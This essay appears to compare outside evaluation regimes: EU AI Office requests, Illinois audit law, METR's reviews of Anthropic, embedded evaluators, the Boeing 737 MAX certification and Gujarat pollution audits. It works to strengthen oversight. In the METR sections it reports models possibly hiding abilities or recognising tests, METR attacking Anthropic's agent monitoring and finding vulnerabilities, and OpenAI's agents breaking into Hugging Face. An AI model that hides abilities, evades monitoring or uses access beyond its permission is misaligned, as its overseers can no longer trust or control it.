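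The AI Office started by asking for documents. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title. Mätzler had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. The requests indicated that the office now expected companies to have their paperwork ready.

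Developers of models with "systemic risk" received extra questions. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. For a small unit, tips from insiders may be the easiest way to decide which model to examine. The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the cheating software could have given regulators such a tip.

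### Where the AI Office gets outside help

The Commission can buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for technical assistance with AI safety. Five cover particular kinds of risk, including biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents. Contractors help the Commission's AI Office model each risk, build evaluations and run them. Because the office chooses the contractors, they don't need to please a developer to win the next contract. But the total is far less than AISI spends in a single year.

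The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who must not have ties to any AI developer. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level, it can send the office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry it out. Most members have other jobs, so the panel is better suited to reviewing a difficult result than to spending five months building a cyber range.

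Developers themselves hire the largest group of outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed it. Meta declined when the code came out. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

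The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can test a frontier model well. Developers can truthfully say that nobody was "qualified" if the standard is very high, or hire an evaluator that will find little if it is low.

Under the code, a signatory also gives the AI Office a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it, and normally includes any reports from outside evaluators. Officials could therefore notice that an evaluator had asked for grey-box access and received only black-box access, and use their own powers to demand more access.

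### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

On 15 July 2026 the AI Office held an online workshop on a proposed system for scoring evaluators. The office had selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 attended. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the meeting and the office's position.

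An evaluator would receive scores for its qualifications and its independence. To be qualified, it needs knowledge of the field the risk involves, such as biology, and skill in evaluating models. A virologist who has never tried to uncover a model's hidden abilities would fall short, as would a machine-learning engineer who couldn't tell whether the model's laboratory advice was correct. To be independent, the evaluator must be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

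Participants liked the proposal overall but raised some concerns, asking for clarifications and suggesting changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops. So far it has described only parts of a scoring system, which falls far short of the formal designation a notified body needs.

Organisations that test models had an interest in how the criteria were written, since the AI Office may later use them to score those organisations. Good criteria would have been hard to write without their help. But any that depend on developers for access or money have a reason to favour a definition of independence that they can meet. The Commission will have to decide, for instance, whether free computing credits from a developer count as financial influence.

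### Illinois's annual audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that much of it follows earlier laws in California and New York, neither of which requires developers to undergo annual outside audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A small company that builds a very capable model has to publish some basic information but doesn't have to be audited.

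The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, the duties that begin then include a disclosure statement to the state and protection for whistleblowers, while other duties, including the audits, begin a year later. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire a third party for an audit every year.

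The Illinois Act requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks and reporting. This is narrower than the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests. Under that section, a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it uses outside assessors. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

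This is mostly a governance audit. If a company's framework requires a biology test before release, the auditor checks that the company ran the test and acted on the result, but doesn't have to repeat the test or judge its quality. The developer also sets its own danger thresholds, so a company could pass by following lax ones. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP similarly focused on procedures.

A competent auditor could still learn a lot, because the developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can make the auditor read this material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they would make it difficult to reanalyse thousands of test results the way FDA statisticians reanalyse a drug trial.

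Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few such people might well qualify.

The Act creates no state register, licence or approval procedure for auditors, and the developer decides whether its candidate meets the conditions. PIP's certifier, by contrast, needed a government's designation. The attorney general could perhaps argue in court that a company with an unqualified auditor had not had a proper audit, but only afterwards.

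State officials also see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why. If the officials ask for the report, the Act again entitles them to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public-records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some, but the Act doesn't specify how.

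A developer that fails to get the audit, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.01% of that revenue. Such a company may worry more about the published report than the fine, particularly if customers or investors read the report.

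### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already done the kind of work that Illinois and the EU want from outside evaluators. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what officials and the public might get from such work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. It also lists weaknesses in this argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

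Two months later Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

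METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A regulator who read only the verdict of "low risk" would miss the more useful finding that the verdict could stop being true as models improve.

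The examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor who had relied on the public report would have rated the monitoring too highly. But METR was still relying on the company's own account, and if Anthropic's staff had left an incident out of the internal report as well, METR would have had no independent way to find it.

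METR had more access for two documents it published on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

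| METR document | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed from it | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Internal risk report only | Nothing | Risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated-research review, 5 November | Private risk report and other internal data | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
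| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | The same | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025 |

Anthropic said it redacted information in the acceleration assessment because it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

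The table shows where the gaps are but doesn't fill them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. When evidence is that ambiguous, much of the conclusion depends on the assessor's judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether a different team would have reached the same one.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave some METR staff employee-like access. That is encouraging, but Anthropic could have ended the arrangement after the criticism, and another developer might have done so.

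### Trusting the evaluator or seeing the evidence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering". He uses the term for any report whose conclusion depends on facts the report doesn't state, and he doesn't mean it as an insult. The alternative is to use only evidence that the reader already has or is allowed to see.

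Readers have to trust an auditor more when it reports a judgement than when it reports a fact. Suppose an auditor writes that a developer ran a jailbreak test 400 times and left 30 failures out of its published figures. Readers can't check this, but they only need to believe that the auditor is honest and can count. If the auditor writes that the safeguards look adequate based on private evidence, readers also have to trust its judgement about AI risk.

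In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for keeping some evidence private. It wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but says that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not holding equity in the company they assess, but under this arrangement Anthropic also applies those criteria itself.

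Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" assumes a more mature science than exists. Accountants check a company's books against established rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. They also can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at alignment tests. Cotra thinks standards will be hard to develop while everyone relies on judgements they can't examine. This concern seems right for questions such as whether a model is misaligned, but it is less of a problem for simpler ones, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

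Assessors who rely on public evidence must decide how to score what a company hasn't disclosed. If they make their best guess, a company with unusually bad results does better by hiding them. Assuming the worst encourages disclosure, but may produce a score that people inside the company know is wrong. Buck Shlegeris says that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

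However, an assessor that uses public evidence has less to lose by annoying a developer. Shlegeris says losing official relationships with AI companies would be a nuisance for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR would lose much more, since its best evidence comes from inside the companies.

In exchange for private access, evaluators may also obscure which company did what. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their own organisations. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made the companies hard to compare and didn't attribute some of its information to a specific company. This probably made it easier to get four competitors to cooperate, but it would frustrate a regulator, which can't order "one of the four companies" to fix its monitoring.

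The AI Office could use Article 91 to request the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, to the extent needed to check compliance. Its staff could then judge whether METR's interpretation was reasonable without revealing Anthropic's research methods to competitors. Illinois officials have no equivalent right under SB 315, although they have more need of one because they have no testers.

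### Who controls an outside test

An evaluator with excellent staff and honest intentions can still depend on others to be able to run its tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for spotting this dependence. They ask who decides what to test and how to score it, who controls the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs, and on what terms the evaluator gets them. They also ask whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluator could publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's permission.

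The answers to the first two questions give four possible positions. The examples come from the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects and of three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes.

| | Controls the resources at least partly | Depends on others for the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used a grant to pay for computing | The makers of AfroBench, a benchmark in 64 African languages, who relied on credits from Google and OpenAI |
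| **Has little or no control over the design** | The EU AI Office, which ran cyber tests that others had designed | Kenya's institute, which wrote tasks for other institutes to run and score |

In the 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules, so the Kenyan staff who could best spot errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. The automated scorers tended to disagree with human reviewers most often on answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. National wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the models, since Canada also has no recorded runs in any of the three exercises.

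Among the African projects, teams that designed the test were rated no more than partially independent unless they also controlled their resources. The two teams that did both were rated "high". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. They also worked from published documents, which can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

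The paper leaves outside evaluators in rich countries for later research, but its questions are useful for them too. METR can decide how to analyse Anthropic's evidence, but Anthropic controls METR's access and can redact the result. METR is therefore closer to the makers of AfroBench than to Sunbird, although its budget is far larger. A developer could change an evaluator's position by signing an agreement that guarantees access for several years and that the developer cannot end because of a critical report.

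The AI Office has the opposite problem. Its position in the table is based on a test in July 2025, a year before it could compel anyone to provide a model. It now has legal control over access, and its contractors can help it design tests, but it still has to learn enough from them to recognise a bad test. Otherwise it will keep running evaluations with weaknesses it can't see.

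## Testing delegated to the company's own engineers

Anthropic doesn't pay the salaries of METR's reviewers, but American aviation relies on reviewers who are less independent. Before airlines can fly a new Boeing model, someone has to confirm that the design meets the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's own employees do most of this work. The FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them. But this system approved the 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

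### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. For more than 50 years, the agency has delegated some of these findings to qualified people outside government, as federal law allows. It used to appoint these people individually. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but all dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised their work.

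In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company and the company appoints individual representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing paid and supervised them, and they normally took concerns to Boeing managers and advisers, who dealt with the FAA. The agency had partly intended this, because individual representatives had been sending its specialists too many questions.

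The FAA was supposed to delegate the well-understood, low-risk parts of a design and keep anything novel or critical to safety. It can delegate more as a project goes on. It then reviews some of the representatives' work and issues the type certificate, which approves the design. It can remove a representative for poor work but seldom does, and under the older system one removal took more than three years.

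The FAA office that supervised Boeing was small. A panel of aviation authorities counted 45 employees there in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42, including 23 engineers. By either count, Boeing had more than 30 representatives for each FAA employee, and the FAA engineers also had their own certification work. In 2015 the inspector general had found that the FAA's supervision of companies across the whole scheme often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than threats to safety.

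### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the front of the plane indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

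In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". A typical reaction took about four seconds, according to Boeing's records. Several authorized representatives knew about the slow response, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative approved the plan. Training mattered commercially because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions.

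At first MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the tail surface by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. It also raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to lower speeds.

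On the day Boeing managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

| FAA office | Its part in approving the 737 MAX | What it knew about the redesign |
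|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements and let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing oversight office | Delegated the certification work on MCAS | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Seattle certification office | Took part in test flights | Knew, but did not tell the other offices |

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA, described it as new and reported that it now worked at low speeds. The committee accepts that the agency received some of this information, but nobody there combined it.

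Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had originally kept responsibility for two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it sent the other back for corrections and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane that March.

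On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

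### How far delegation was to blame

Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the danger. In December 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The following June, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, the same engineer recommended that Boeing look into them. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them. The company's engineers knew enough to spot the problems, but their warnings went to people who wanted to finish the plane.

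In 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing did not give the employees who represented the FAA enough independence. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that an engineer could work on a design for Boeing and then approve it for the FAA. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

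Delegation was not the only cause. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and didn't tell their colleagues. The agency also certified the MAX as a variant of a plane from 1967, which focused attention on individual changes rather than on how the whole aircraft would behave. Taking back every finding from Boeing would have fixed neither problem. The panel of aviation authorities thought FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have discovered that it could overpower the pilots' other controls. That seems likely, but someone would have had to tell them about the redesign.

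### The case for delegation

A regulator that made every finding itself would need a huge staff. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA's Boeing office has a few dozen people and would need far more to replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives, even if many of them did this work only part of the time. Many of the qualified candidates would already work for Boeing. Delegation also uses company engineers' knowledge of their own design, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

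Supporters can also point out that from 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in an accident, over roughly 90 million flights. That record isn't due to delegation alone, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep planes safe, and many of the planes in service were older than the 2005 scheme. But it would be unlikely if company engineers routinely approved dangerous designs.

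Sometimes the regulator's own staff judge a risk better than the company's engineers do. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 in a steel container in case they caught fire. Collins said that FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who concluded that the batteries didn't need one. In January 2013 batteries burned or smoked on two 787s, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It later required an enclosure.

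### The 2020 law and what the FAA has returned

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One of its main limits on delegation, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), is that the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly a pilot will react, before it delegates certification work on safety-critical design features. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's four-second figure before delegating that work.

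The Act also requires the FAA to approve newly appointed representatives and to assign them advisers from its own staff, so they again have a direct contact at the agency. The FAA can impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations.

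The Act required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) says the agency agrees with all of them. Boeing had by then reorganised how its representatives were managed, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through pay and rankings, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

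Separately, the FAA took back the job of certifying before delivery that each new plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, because of problems in production. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years instead of the usual five.

In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume these checks, saying that quality had steadily improved, though the agency's data showed more problems per inspection, according to Cantwell's letter. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA was certifying every new 737 MAX itself at the time, so government staff had cleared that plane. Final checks are a poor way to find a fault that workers have already covered with other parts. That October, the Department of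 Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called the agency's oversight of Boeing production "not effective".

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it began alternating weeks with Boeing on the final checks. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 planes, because the two had been reporting similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to look for defects earlier in production.

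Having the FAA and Boeing take turns checking planes was a sensible test, and it took less work than checking every plane twice. But the two sides checked different planes, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings also don't rule out defects that both sides missed. The limits on delegating design work are still in force, and they matter more for preventing another failure like MCAS than who checks individual planes.

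### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, and their testers have no official role like that of Boeing's representatives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators about the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. This lets them examine things they can't see by testing a model from outside, such as how well the company monitors the AI agents its staff use.

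METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

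The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

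On-site access can also make a company's secrets easier to protect, since evaluators can use sensitive systems without taking data off-site. But evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, and employees have to spend time helping them.

The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which internal models and records evaluators should see, and when a developer should be able to delay or redact a report. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, and asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators.

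*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. If the EU employed these teams, they would resemble the inspectors that the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. They could report directly to the AI Office, which can already demand information and fine developers. But placing two people at each of five developers would take up more than a quarter of the AI Office's 36-person enforcement unit.

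### Which of the FAA's problems embedding would avoid

Embedded evaluators would be in a better position than Boeing's representatives were, mainly because they would work for someone other than the company being evaluated and could publish what they found.

| | Boeing's representatives before the 2020 law | Embedded evaluators under Charnock and colleagues' proposal | EU teams, if the EU employed them |
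|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Boeing | The developer and an outside organisation, by agreement | The EU |
| Who pays their salaries | Boeing | The outside organisation | The EU |
| Where concerns go | Boeing managers, who dealt with the FAA | The developer's safety chief and board, the public, and a government body as a last resort | The AI Office |
| Can they approve a product? | They could make findings for the FAA | No | The EU has no approval step before release |

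Like METR today, they would still depend on the developer for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let AISI test its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a company that makes such decisions alone can also reverse them.

Embedding evaluators in the company should help most with late changes like the MCAS redesign. An evaluator who was there throughout a model's development could notice that the company had retrained it or weakened its monitoring since the last safety assessment, while one whose short visit ended before the change would miss it.

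If evaluators could read internal documents freely, they could also find results that no rule requires the company to report, such as the ten-second simulator test. They might still overlook such results in a large volume of records. The House committee, which had 18 months to investigate, received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others.

Embedding evaluators in the company wouldn't solve the staffing problem the FAA had. The assessments so far have involved a few people for days or weeks, while the FAA had more than 40 employees supervising Boeing full-time and still missed the redesign. Embedded evaluators may also come to see problems the way the company's employees do, which is one reason to rotate them.

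Embedding evaluators would not settle what counts as safe either. Martino Lena argues that access alone leaves developers to define the standards they have to meet. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, for example, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling to do the task. This is cautious because it avoids underestimating the model. An embedded evaluator could see how OpenAI made the choice, but a regulator that wanted every developer to count refusals the same way would have to require it.

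An AI regulator could also follow the 2020 law by giving developers' own testers a direct contact on its staff and protecting them from retaliation. This would cost much less than putting a team in every company. A Boeing engineer asked the right question about MCAS almost three years before the first crash, and could have put it to the FAA through such a contact.

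## Evidence on capture by industry and by politicians

Boeing chose and paid the engineers who approved parts of the 737 MAX, and PIP chose and paid the firm that certified its breast implants. A single failure can't show how much the payment mattered, because testers also fail through carelessness. Studies that compare testers under different incentives are better evidence, and the most useful one is of pollution auditors in India. When researchers changed who hired and paid the auditors, and checked their work, false reports fell by about 80%.

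### Four routes to capture

A company can influence a tester by paying it or by choosing it. The two usually go together, but drug companies pay fees to the European Medicines Agency without choosing which countries assess their drugs. A tester may also go easy on a company it hopes to work for later. Politicians can pressure public testers through budgets, appointments and decisions about what to publish.

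| Who tests | Payment by the company | Selection by the company | Hopes of a later job | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body's own staff | Only through fees to the agency | No, unless the body needs permission to test | Yes | Yes |
| Network of public agencies | Only through fees | Seldom | Yes | Yes, but no single government controls the result |
| Evaluator appointed by a public body | No | No | Yes, including hopes of consulting work | Yes, through the contract |
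| Evaluator hired by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | They already have the job and could lose it | Little |

A regulator that tests in-house therefore avoids most of the first two problems but still faces the other two. How much that helps depends on how strong each influence is in practice.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file an annual environmental audit. Under the original rules the plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its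 certification for false reports.

Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

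- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings by making unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

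Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Those plants' auditors didn't know about the visits, so the results show how honest they were when they expected no check.

Auditors under the old rules were not very honest. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious.

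| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

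Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old rules raise the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

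The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because they had the most reason to fear what the board would do with an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a plant emitted over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it emitted less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Why the experiment can't identify the best safeguard

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of the changes at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change. Doing so would have required separate groups with different combinations of rules, and 473 plants were too few for that.

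The changes also probably depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still picks its auditor, a reputation for leniency will still help auditors get work. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, they will still skip measurements. Without back-checks, even a well-paid auditor could invent the numbers.

At the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, auditors' reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonuses helped, but it is a comparison over time, and something else may have changed at the same time.

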